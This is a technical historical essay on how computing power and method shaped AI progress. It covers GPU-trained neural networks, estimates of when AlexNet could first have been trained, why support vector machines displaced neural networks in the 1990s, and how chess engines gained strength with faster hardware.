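Researchers tried neural networks on graphics chips almost as soon as the chips became programmable. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, cites Oh and Jung (2004) as an early example. Neural networks suited the chips better than support vector machines did, because they needed less access to memory. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla and colleagues rewrote each convolution as a multiplication of two tables of numbers, which both ordinary processors and graphics chips can do efficiently.

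Before CUDA, programmers had to express non-graphics calculations for graphics chips as drawing operations, as Peddie (2026) explains in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*. With CUDA, they could write them in C. In 2009, Raina and colleagues used graphics chips for deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data, and Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition. Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* that CUDA made training convolutional networks about a hundred times faster.

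Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland, who had trained the large plain digit networks of 2010, moved on to convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a program that trained them in days instead of months. They wrote that "computational speed is still a limiting factor" because researchers mostly choose the parts of such networks by trial and error. The faster program let them run many trials. For NORB, a set of pictures of solid objects, they trained the same network 250 times under four conditions. At about five passes per run, this would take one graphics card about 25 days, and they had four. An ordinary processor would have needed nearly three years if it was 40 times slower, as it was for their plain networks.

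In 2011 a network from this group won four image-recognition contests. In one, on traffic signs, a set of these networks misread 0.56% of the signs, compared with 1.19% for people. The best method without a neural network made six times as many mistakes as the networks. By 2012 the group had won eight international contests in three years, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, and it had started winning them before dropout existed. The January 2011 version of the network also used the older tanh units. But these contests used much smaller sets of pictures, and in Hsu's account the results did not move the field of computer vision. LeCun, who was in the audience when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, called it a turning point and proof.

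ImageNet therefore gave a large network enough examples to learn from, and it was hard enough that sceptics took notice. Fei-Fei Li began it at Princeton in 2007, when a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Her team used Mechanical Turk instead and finished in two years. But the data alone did not produce a breakthrough either. The winners of the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, used support vector machines, and the second winner barely improved on the first.

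Dropout arrived last, less than three months before the contest. It probably wasn't essential to winning. On the 2010 version of the test, AlexNet's top-1 error was 37.5%, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method. If removing dropout had raised AlexNet's error by 6.2 points, as it did for a smaller network, the error would have been 43.7%. AlexNet would still have led, but by two points instead of eight, which would have been easier to dismiss.

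### The same run on older machines

To see how early someone could have trained AlexNet, we need its total arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown (2020), two OpenAI researchers, retrained it for *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. By their count, reading one picture takes about 770 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. Training takes about three times as much work as reading, and they used 1.28 million pictures and 90 passes, so the total is

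770 million × 2 × 3 × 1.28 million × 90 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Training the 2012 network took about eight million times as much computation as training the 1989 digit reader. It would have taken nearly 70,000 years on LeCun's Sun workstation, and about 170 years on a good 1997 personal computer performing 100 million useful operations per second.

No machine sustains its maximum speed on real work. A GTX 580 can perform at most 1.58 trillion operations per second, so two of them could have done about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in five and a half days. Krizhevsky's program achieved roughly 35% of that. The older machines in the table are assumed to run at 10% to 35% of their maximum speed, except for the cluster from 2000, which is listed at the speed it achieved while training a neural network.

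| Machine | Maximum speed (operations per second) | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 | 1.8 trillion | 10 to 34 days |
| Cluster of 196 Pentium III processors, 2000 | 0.16 trillion (measured) | 38 days |
| Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Apple computers, 2003 | 17.6 trillion | 1 to 3½ days |
| One GeForce 8800 GTX graphics card, on sale in 2007 | 0.35 trillion | 51 to 178 days |

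By this arithmetic, AlexNet could have been trained in 1997, but only on a machine that cost roughly $50 million and that the US government had bought to simulate nuclear weapons. Virginia Tech's cluster, which was one of the fastest computers in the world, cost about $5 million, and the 8800 GTX graphics card cost about $600.

Researchers actually trained a large neural network on the cluster from 2000, which cost about $151,000. The network had 1.73 million weights and learned to read printed Japanese characters from nine million examples, several times as many images as the ImageNet contest used.

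AlexNet would have been harder to run on that cluster. It has 35 times as many weights, and the processors must share every adjustment to them. Training AlexNet took about 840,000 adjustments, one for every 128 pictures. The cluster would have needed about four seconds to do the arithmetic for each adjustment, but sending all 60 million weights over a 100-megabit connection, common in clusters of that time, takes 19 seconds. If the processors had exchanged all the weights each time, the communication alone would have taken more than six months.

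A good programmer could have avoided most of this traffic. The three ordinary layers hold at least 95% of the weights but do little of the arithmetic, so the program could keep their weights in place and send the units' much smaller outputs instead. But someone would have had to work that out and write the code for a network that nobody yet had reason to think would work. The same problem would have been worse on ASCI Red, which had more than 9,000 processors. It was manageable on two graphics cards in one computer because each card could read the other's memory directly.

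The 8800 GTX had a different limitation, which was its memory of only 768 megabytes. The weights, their error signals and a running average of past adjustments would have filled about 720 of those, so each run would have needed several cards. Early software also used the chips less well. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster when they moved it from one generation of cards to the next, and newer cards were also easier to program.

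### AlexNet with the methods of 2019

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained each network only until it matched the 20.9% top-5 error of their own copy of AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute because it took 4 passes through the training images instead of 90, and each pass took half the arithmetic.

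| Machine | Time with the 2019 network |
|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 5 to 18 hours |
| Pentium III cluster, 2000 | 20 hours |
| Virginia Tech's cluster, 2003 | half an hour to 2 hours |
| One 8800 GTX, 2007 | 28 hours to 4 days |

Even the 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 would have finished training AlexNet in under four years, so there was a large hardware overhang. In 2007, a student with AlexNet's design, the training pictures and one graphics card could have matched its performance over a weekend.

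The factor of 44 is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which the later networks reduced their learning rate, which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient. But they did not tune the later networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, and doing so could have raised the factor. EfficientNet does less arithmetic than AlexNet for each number it fetches from memory, so it would probably have run at a smaller share of an old machine's full speed.

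The comparison leaves out the research and computing that went into finding EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to several inventions, including residual connections and batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range during training. Another was architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the good ones. They counted only the computing used in the final training run, and they point out that architecture search increases the total used in development even when it reduces the amount needed for that run. Researchers spent seven years on these improvements, using hardware that became about eleven times more efficient in that time. The overhang is good evidence that better methods could have replaced a lot of hardware, but not that anyone with the hardware of 2007 would have found them.

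Hernandez and Brown also think the factor of 44 understates progress in methods, because the measurement starts with AlexNet. Nobody knows how much compute the runner-up's approach would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, or whether it could have matched it.

### How close the team was to the limit of 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote that GPU memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the size of AlexNet, which was trained in a bedroom. They expected faster GPUs and more data alone to improve their results. Compute constrained the project throughout.

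Computing power was not a binding constraint for the world as a whole. Epoch AI simulated the largest training run possible on GTX 580s in three months while keeping the cards busy. It came to 10²⁶ operations, nearly 200 million times as many as AlexNet used and enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023. The run would have needed 16 million cards, which would have cost around $5 billion at $300 each, excluding buildings and electricity. Some of the simulation's inputs, such as the delay in sending data between cards, are guesses, but the run is so much larger than AlexNet's that errors in them hardly matter.

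A smaller budget of $50,000 would have bought about 160 cards at the same price, and in three months they could have done roughly a thousand times as much calculation as training AlexNet took. Many companies and universities could have afforded that in 2012, but none of them had tried even the two-card version on ImageNet.

However, a team with 160 cards would soon have run into another limit, because AlexNet already tended to memorise its 1.2 million pictures, even though the program multiplied them by cropping and mirroring. A much larger network would have needed more labelled pictures or better ways to prevent memorising. The extra cards would have been most useful for trying out designs. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. At five and a half days per run, his computer could have completed at most 66 full runs in that time. With 160 cards, he could have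 done as many in about a week.

### How much earlier?

The breakthrough could have come in 2010 or 2011 with the fewest assumptions. By January 2011 the ImageNet pictures, the graphics cards, rectified linear units and a fast program for convolutional networks all existed, and someone only had to combine them. Cireşan's group had nearly everything it needed and was winning other contests. Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet in 2011, and if he had done so a year earlier, their team might well have won that year's contest. The team would have had to work without dropout or invent it sooner, so its margin would probably have been smaller.

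A breakthrough around 2007 would have required an earlier ImageNet. Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 and Li's team needed about two years, so a dataset by the end of 2007 was possible if someone had started at once. This didn't happen mostly because few researchers thought so many pictures would help. Compute would have been a minor expense. Sixty-six runs at 51 days each would have kept nine 8800 GTX cards busy for a year and cost about $5,500. If the software had been as slow as in the pessimistic estimate, the runs would have needed about 32 cards, costing $19,000.

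This answer also assumes that someone already knew the methods. Discovering dropout and rectified units took little computing power. Dropout helped even the tiny digit network when Karpathy added it, and Fukushima had used the rectified function in the 1960s. But CUDA came out only in 2007, and few people had Krizhevsky's skill at programming graphics chips. If writing the code took a year and the trials took another, 2009 looks more realistic than 2007. That is still three years before AlexNet, and a shortage of compute does not explain that gap well.

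Arguing that the breakthrough could have come in the late 1990s requires much stronger assumptions, starting with how the pictures would have been collected. Understanding AI argues that collecting them before Google and Mechanical Turk would have been hugely expensive. It would certainly have been slow, but perhaps less expensive than that suggests. Scanning only the contest's 1.2 million pictures from printed photographs, at one a minute, would take 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's working time. Having three people check each picture for ten seconds would add another five years. By comparison, Lenat and Feigenbaum had proposed 200 person-years for typing in common knowledge, and Lenat found backers. It would have been harder to find more than a thousand different photographs of each of a thousand kinds of object without a search engine.

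The next assumption is access to a very large computer. One run was feasible on ASCI Red, but 66 runs would have occupied the whole machine for between 21 months and six years. By 2000, seven clusters like the one used to read Japanese characters could have completed 66 runs in about a year, provided that a programmer had worked out how to move the weights around. The clusters would have cost just over $1 million, which a government agency or a large company could have paid.

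But nobody would have known in advance that 66 runs would lead to anything. In 2000 a funder would have had to pay for the pictures, the machines and the programmers together, since any one of them would have been of little use without the others. Most machine learning researchers had also turned away from neural networks by then. Krizhevsky could try the same thing with two graphics cards and a dataset that Li had already paid for. AlexNet had been possible for years before 2012, but falling prices made it cheap enough for two students to try before others believed in it.

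Knowing the 2012 method in advance would have helped earlier researchers enormously, but nobody can measure how much of it they could have worked out for themselves. Hernandez and Brown considered asking what an elite team of 2012 could have achieved with far more compute, but dropped the question because no one can observe the answer. They suggested instead giving the problem to clever physicists and mathematicians who had never learned modern machine learning, and withholding the published results from them. This experiment would show how quickly people find such methods once they have fast machines, but Hernandez and Brown thought it would be very expensive.

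## Why support vector machines displaced neural networks in the 1990s

By 2000 most machine learning researchers had given up on neural networks, and many had moved to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes. The SVM came from Bell Labs, the same laboratory that produced the 1989 digit reader. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that everybody in Larry Jackel's group there was working on neural networks at the time, and that her husband, Bernhard Boser, was building special hardware for them. In 1991 Boser spent the couple's last three months before a move to Berkeley programming a method that Vladimir Vapnik, who shared Guyon's office, had invented in the 1960s.

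Vapnik's method could draw only straight boundaries. He suggested multiplying the measurements together to get curved ones. Guyon proposed a way that needed less computation, now called the kernel trick, which three Soviet researchers had used in the 1960s. Vapnik resisted at first because the three had belonged to a rival team at his institute, but Boser tried it anyway and it worked.

### The widest margin

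Suppose each example is a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel, with a label y of +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b. It answers +1 if the total, w·x + b, is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary between the two answers is where the total is zero. When one boundary separates the training examples, many others usually do too, and some pass so close to an example that a slightly different example would fall on the wrong side. Vapnik's method picks the boundary with the widest margin, the empty strip between the two classes.

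*Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels* gives the problem as follows:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The condition puts every example on the correct side of the boundary, with a total of at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other. The strip between those two values has a width of 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the smallest weights give the widest strip. The examples on the edges of the strip are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting any other example would not move it.

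Classes in real data often overlap, and then no boundary satisfies the condition. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) therefore allows some examples to fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty whose size the user chooses.

### Curved boundaries from a kernel

Suppose a medical reading is abnormal if it is much too high or much too low. The training examples are −2 and 2, which are abnormal (+1), and 0, which is normal (−1). No single cut-off separates the abnormal readings from the normal one. But if we square each reading, we get 4, 4 and 0, and a cut-off at 2 works.

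Pictures have too many such products to write out. Cortes and Vapnik worked with images of 256 pixels, for which products of up to two pixels give about 33,000 features and products of up to seven give about 10¹⁶. However, the SVM never needs the features themselves. It needs only the dot product of each pair of examples, meaning the sum of the products of their matching features, and a kernel is a function that calculates this directly. For a single reading, the kernel

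K(u, v) = (1 + uv)²

equals the dot product of (1, √2u, u²) and (1, √2v, v²). With u = 2 and v = 3, the kernel gives 7² = 49, and the long way gives 1 + 12 + 36 = 49.

For the three medical readings, the widest-margin solution is

f(x) = K(−2, x)/16 + K(2, x)/16 − K(0, x)/8 − 1.

A new reading of 3 scores 25/16 + 49/16 − 1/8 − 1 = 3.5, so it is abnormal. A reading of 1 scores −0.5, so it is normal. The score simplifies to x²/2 − 1, which changes sign at about ±1.41. For the 256-pixel images, even the seventh-degree kernel takes only 256 multiplications, plus a few more to raise the result to the seventh power.

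Cortes and Vapnik cited a theorem that limits the risk of a classifier with 10¹⁶ features memorising its training examples. If the classes are separable, the expected error rate is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, however many features there are. On about 7,300 postal digits, going from third-degree to seventh-degree products multiplied the number of features by about ten billion, but the test error barely changed, from 4.4% to 4.3%.

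### One optimum and many

Once the user has chosen a kernel and a penalty, the SVM's training problem has exactly one best boundary, so two laboratories with the same data and settings will get the same classifier. A neural network has no such guarantee, because its result depends on the random starting weights and on how far each adjustment moves them.

In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described how they trained LeNet-5, a successor to the 1989 digit reader. They chose the number of layers, the filters in each layer and the range of starting weights, then trained the network over twenty passes through the data, using five successive step sizes. They reported that networks getting stuck at poor solutions did not seem to be a major problem in practice, but called this a theoretical mystery. The SVM's single optimum therefore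 did more to reassure researchers than to improve accuracy.

An SVM also needs some tuning. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) describes choosing two settings, kernel width and penalty size, by trying a grid of values. Trying five values of each would take 25 runs and no special skill, whereas designing a good network could easily take hundreds of runs. When slow computers made each run take days, the SVM had an advantage because it needed fewer runs, and this probably contributed to its success.

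### Comparing every pair

The SVM's main cost is that it compares every training example with every other. The results form a table called the kernel matrix, which has n² entries for n examples. At four bytes per entry, it needs this much memory:

| Training examples | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 million | 400 megabytes |
| 60,000, as in MNIST | 3.6 billion | 14.4 gigabytes |
| 1.2 million, as in the ImageNet contest | 1.44 trillion | 5.8 terabytes |

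Storing each pair only once would halve these figures, but even 200 megabytes was a lot for a mid-1990s workstation. Cortes and Vapnik avoided storing the whole matrix. They solved the problem for a small portion of the data, kept only its support vectors, added the examples from the next portion that violated the margin, and solved it again. On 60,000 digits, the classifier with the most support vectors had 2,765, and their matrix takes only about 31 megabytes.

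This shortcut helps much less when the classes are hard to separate. In one of Bengio and LeCun's tests on pictures of toys, 28% of the training examples became support vectors. At that rate, 1.2 million pictures would leave 336,000 support vectors, and their matrix would take about 450 gigabytes. Bengio and LeCun also wrote that the training time of most kernel algorithms grows at least with the square of the number of examples, whereas the time for one pass of backpropagation grows only in proportion to that number. An SVM with a straight boundary needs no matrix because it can store one weight per feature. Teams could therefore still use SVMs on ImageNet if they first designed good features by hand.

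On small problems, the SVM needed little enough computation to run on much older machines. The postal-digit classifiers that used products of two pixels needed an average of only 127 support vectors each. A working set of 300 images and its kernel matrix would have taken about 167,000 numbers, which would have fit in the memory of a PDP-10. Comparing all 7,300 images with 127 support vectors would have taken that machine between eight minutes and five hours, depending on how efficient the program was. Training would have needed many such rounds for each of ten classifiers, so it would have been slow but probably possible. The two main ideas were both available by 1965, and nobody in the Bell Labs story was waiting for a faster computer to combine them, so the SVM itself seems to have been late because the idea of combining them was missing.

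### Eleven researchers and 60,000 digits

In the mid-1990s eleven Bell Labs researchers, including Vapnik, Guyon and LeCun, tested their methods against each other on MNIST. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, reported these results, with times for a Sparc 10 workstation:

| Method | Test error | Training time | Time to read one digit | Memory to read digits |
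|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | 1.7% | 3 days | 0.015 seconds | 0.012 MB |
| Plain network, on straightened images | 1.6% | 7 days | 0.1 seconds | 0.49 MB |
| LeNet-4, a larger convolutional network | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 seconds | 0.068 MB |
| SVM | 1.1% | 10 days | 2 seconds | 11 MB |
| LeNet-5, trained on extra distorted digits | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 seconds | 0.24 MB |

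Three LeNet-4 networks combined had the lowest error rate, 0.7%, after 35 days of training. The SVM matched the error rate of a single LeNet-4 and took four days less to train. But it needed ten seconds to read a five-digit postal code, while LeNet-4 needed 0.15 seconds, because the SVM had to compare each digit with thousands of stored images.

By 1998 other researchers had improved the SVM. An ordinary SVM took about 14 million multiplications per digit, according to LeCun and colleagues. A compressed version with an error rate of 1.1% took 650,000, only about 60% more than LeNet-5. Another version, which took roughly twice as many multiplications as the ordinary SVM, had an error rate of 0.8%, the same as LeNet-5. Since the error rates were uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, neither method was clearly more accurate.

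SVMs compared much better with neural networks that weren't convolutional. On the regular MNIST images, an ordinary SVM misread 1.4% of the digits, while plain networks misread 4.5% to 4.7% with one hidden layer and about 3% with two. The SVM used no information about how the pixels were arranged, so it would have done equally well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Researchers with medical records or financial data could not use filters designed for pictures, so an SVM was a very sensible choice for them.

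The gap had little to do with what plain networks could achieve. Bengio and LeCun list a 2003 result by Simard and colleagues in which a plain network with 800 hidden units reached 1.6%. The 1998 tests had included a network with 1,000 units, so the improvement must have come from better or longer training rather than a larger network.

### Theory, convenience or fashion?

In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two bets. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with definite conditions and bounds, of why large neural networks trained on large datasets worked so well. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, on the condition that he would also win if he developed the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second. In 2007 Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that convolutional networks still had only very general error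 guarantees, but that companies were using them to read cheques and detect faces.

The bets suggest how much a good theory mattered to people in the field. But the SVM's guarantee was fairly loose. Cortes and Vapnik's classifier for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors among 60,000 examples, which gives an error limit of 4.6%. Its measured error was 0.63%. A program that always answered "not a 9" would be wrong only about 10% of the time, so a bank deciding whether to buy the classifier would not have learned much from the 4.6% limit. Testing the classifier on new digits gave a far better estimate of its error.

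Hinton blamed slow computers and small datasets for the decline of neural networks, and the Bell Labs results partly support him. LeCun and colleagues wrote that a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training in 1989 and more data than anyone had, so nobody considered it. But the SVM also took ten days to train on MNIST, so slow machines hampered both methods. More compute would have helped LeNet-5 only a little on this task. When researchers later trained it for longer, its error fell from 0.95% to 0.80%, or fifteen fewer mistakes in 10,000.

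Small datasets are a better explanation. Mitchell's lecture *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026) includes an interview in which Hinton recalls that one of his best-known experiments of the 1980s had only 112 examples. With so few, an SVM's kernel matrix would have had only about 12,500 entries, and a network's ability to process millions of examples with little computation would have given it no advantage. LeCun and colleagues predicted in 1998 that the advantage of networks would become more striking as databases grew.

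Fashion probably also played a part. Mitchell calls the 1990s a "sea change" in which statistical and probabilistic methods entered machine learning. His main example is graphical models, which represent how likely various facts are given others. SVMs suited this more mathematical style. But industry kept using neural networks. LeCun and colleagues noted in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial character-recognition systems used neural networks trained by backpropagation.

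The two camps were also closer than the later history suggests. Cortes and Vapnik called their invention a "support-vector network" and described it as having two layers. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a joint abstract by LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues, treated neural networks and support vector machines as kinds of gradient-based learning.

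Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. Researchers seem to have chosen SVMs mainly for their convenience and theory. They lost little by this choice in the 1990s, because datasets were too small and machines too slow for a large network to do much better on most problems.

### Giving an SVM more computing power

If neural networks needed only faster machines, it matters how much the same machines would have helped SVMs. Bengio and LeCun reported a test of both on NORB, a set of pictures that Cireşan's group later used. The pictures show fifty toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. The networks and SVMs trained on 25 of the toys and then classified the other 25.

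The easier version showed each toy alone against a plain background and had 24,300 training examples. The SVM misclassified 11.6% after eight hours of training on a 1-gigahertz processor. A convolutional network misclassified 10.4% after about an hour and 6.0% after seven and a half hours.

The harder version had 291,600 training examples, with the toys slightly shifted and rotated and placed on cluttered backgrounds. It added a sixth category for pictures with no toy. The researchers ran the SVMs on a cluster of 64 processors and converted the running times to their equivalent on a single 1-gigahertz machine.

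| Method | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on raw pixels | 43.3% | 7.6 days |
| Convolutional network, 1 pass | 16.4% | 7 hours |
| Convolutional network, 5 passes | 7.5% | 35 hours |
| Convolutional network, 14 passes | 7.2% | 4.1 days |
| SVM on features learned by the network | 5.9% | 5.5 hours, plus the network's training |

The SVM used more compute than the network and made six times as many mistakes. Its kernel measured how similar two whole pictures were, pixel by pixel, and most of the pixels belonged to the background. Even without clutter, each toy appeared from 162 angles under six kinds of lighting, or 972 views. Shifting each view by up to three pixels in any direction gives 49 positions, so a program that stored a separate example for each combination would need nearly 48,000 per toy. A convolutional network can apply what it learns about an edge or a wheel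 at every position.

The last row of the table shows that an SVM used the network's learned features better than the network's own final layer did. The SVM's weakness was therefore its fixed way of comparing pictures, which more compute alone would not have corrected. However, two leading advocates of neural networks reported this test, and it used only one type of kernel on raw pixels. A kernel designed for pictures might have done much better.

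Neural networks don't automatically benefit more than SVMs from extra compute either. Several groups gave their methods far more examples to process by training on distorted MNIST digits. Bengio and LeCun report that an SVM reached an error rate of 0.67% and a plain neural network 0.70%, which is practically a tie. Simard's convolutional network reached 0.40%. The extra examples helped all three, but only the convolutional network, whose design suited images, did clearly better than the others.

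## Chess and Go: playing strength as hardware got faster

Games allow a more direct test of the effect of computing power than recognizing photographs or postal codes does. A programmer can play two copies of the same program against each other, give one copy more time, and count the wins. The two players then differ only in compute.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, which converts a gap in ratings into an expected score. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player 200 points above about 76%. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts the usual threshold for a master at 2200 and for a grandmaster at 2500. Garry Kasparov's best rating was 2851.

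### How a chess program looks ahead

Chess programs follow a design that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on down to a fixed depth. These moves form a tree in which each level is one move by one player. At the bottom, an evaluation function scores each position, mostly by counting the pieces and adding smaller amounts for things such as king safety. The program then works back up the tree, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move.

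A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six levels ahead means scoring 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, positions. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game even, then tries a second move and sees that the opponent can reply by taking the program's queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without checking other replies, because that one reply proves the move is worse. If the program always tries the best moves first, it needs to score only about 86,000 positions to look six levels ahead. Each extra level then multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35.

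Quiescence search also saved a lot of work. Counting pieces is misleading in the middle of an exchange, so it follows captures beyond the fixed depth until the position settles. Hsu cites a 1978 measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched a program that searched four levels deeper without it. Four extra levels can multiply the work by a thousand, while quiescence search multiplies it by two to four, so in chess this idea could replace several hundred times the compute.

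### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon began building a chess machine called Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. By 1980 its special circuits examined 160,000 positions a second. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* reports that in 1982 this $17,000 machine beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer.

Thompson played versions of Belle against each other in twenty-game matches, with one version looking one level further ahead than the other. The three-level version scored four of the twenty points against the four-level version, a gap of about 240 Elo points. In a larger experiment, versions looking four to nine levels ahead all played one another. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 points per extra level in the first experiment and 217 in the second.

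These results roughly fit a rule suggested by Monty Newborn, who studied computer chess, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. If each extra level takes 5.5 times as long, reaching it in the same time requires about two and a half doublings of speed, since 2^2.46 is 5.5. At 100 points per doubling, each level adds about 250 points.

The rule worked for searches of four to six levels, but ratings rose more slowly with deeper searches. Twenty games are too few to show exactly where the slowdown began. The four-level version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-level version, which implies a gap of 168 points. By Heinz's formula for statistical error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 20 to 430 points.

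Heinz therefore ran matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each with a commercial program, Fritz 6.

| Levels searched | Games won by the deeper version | Games drawn | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 101 |
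| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 84 |

The gain from searching one level deeper fell by half. Haworth later recalculated the statistics and found even stronger evidence for diminishing returns than Heinz had thought. The deeper version lost about 11% of its games at every depth, but as depth increased it won fewer and drew more. Part of the decline probably comes from chess itself, since two players who make few mistakes usually draw.

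Chess knowledge may also have reduced the gain from speed. Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon tested its machine Hitech and a version with less knowledge, Lotech. Lotech gained 232 rating points per extra level of search and Hitech gained 195. With only 16 games per match, the difference could be luck, but it makes sense if deeper search finds by calculation some of what was already built into Hitech.

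### A thousand times faster than Belle

Hsu, who designed the chips for IBM's Deep Blue, wrote that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a Belle-class machine became a thousand times faster. The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and searched a sustained 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times Belle's speed.

That is just over ten doublings. At 100 points each, they would have raised Belle's rating of about 2200 to more than 3200. Deep Blue performed at about 2875 when it beat Kasparov, a gain of 65 points per doubling, and some of that gain came from better chess knowledge. Hsu warned against taking a rating from six games too seriously, but 65 points is close to what the team had planned for. Neil Thompson and colleagues quote the team's estimate of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling.

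Ken Thompson estimated in the early 1980s that a machine looking 12 or 13 levels ahead could compete for the world title. Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12 levels, although it followed some forcing lines to about 40. Other experts' forecasts were less accurate. In 1990 Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future, while Hsu's group projected that searching 14 or 15 levels would produce a rating of 3400. Regan places Deep Blue between these two forecasts.

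Berliner was partly right about knowledge. In the first match, in 1996, Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but Kasparov then identified its weaknesses and won the last two easily. For the rematch, Hsu put as much chess knowledge as he could on the chips and treated speed as secondary. Kasparov needed very little search. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimated that a human player examines two positions a second.

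A hardware bug let Hsu roughly measure how much the chip's chess knowledge added to its playing strength. In early 1997 the bug slowed a single chip to about the search speed of the best commercial programs on a personal computer. The chip still won all ten games against two of those programs, so it was probably at least 200 rating points stronger. But using this knowledge also took computing power. An ordinary processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the chip's work on one position. At that rate, even the slowed chip did the equivalent of more than five billion instructions a second, far beyond any personal computer of the time. A PC program could have used the same knowledge, but it would have searched much more slowly.

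### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop

Deep Blue showed that a known method could beat the world champion on a fast enough machine. In 2019 Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested whether the machine had to be that fast. He limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, could examine, and ran 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs. Stockfish was rated about 3400 on a modern computer and 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 486 desktop computer from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS.

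By this estimate, an ordinary desktop could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did. The desktop would have examined roughly 250,000 to 600,000 positions per move, while Deep Blue examined nearly 40 billion.

Stockfish needs so few positions because it searches selectively. It looks less deeply at moves that seemed poor in an earlier, shallower search. It also tests what happens if it skips its own turn, and if its position is still good enough, it stops searching that line. Regan writes that with such methods, each extra level can multiply the work by less than two instead of by six. 250,000 positions cover about seven levels at a factor of six and about 18 at a factor of two. The extra levels are less reliable, because the program sometimes skips a good move. A contributor to the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* put the gain from one more level at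 only about 50 points.

Hippke's estimate has several weaknesses. He simulated the old computer by limiting the search instead of running Stockfish on a real 486. He converted positions into MIPS, and MIPS into years, using published benchmarks that don't always agree. One lists a 75 MHz Pentium at 6,200 positions a second, while another lists a 150 MHz Pentium at only 5,600, so his figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Stockfish also had 1 GB of memory, far more than a normal desktop had in 1994, though he later concluded that memory size matters little. Stockfish's rating came from games against other programs and Kasparov's from games against people, and the two scales may not match.

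Hippke repeated the test in 2021 for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and found that the gain from doubling the thinking time depended heavily on the starting speed. On a fast modern machine it was only 14 points. The gain also shrank as speed increased for another engine, Houdini 3, whose ratings below assume a rating of 3200 at about four million positions per move.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain from doubling |
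|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1280 | 303 |
| 16,000 | 2100 | 208 |
| 128,000 | 2643 | 136 |
| 1 million | 3028 | 93 |
| 2 million | 3121 | 79 |

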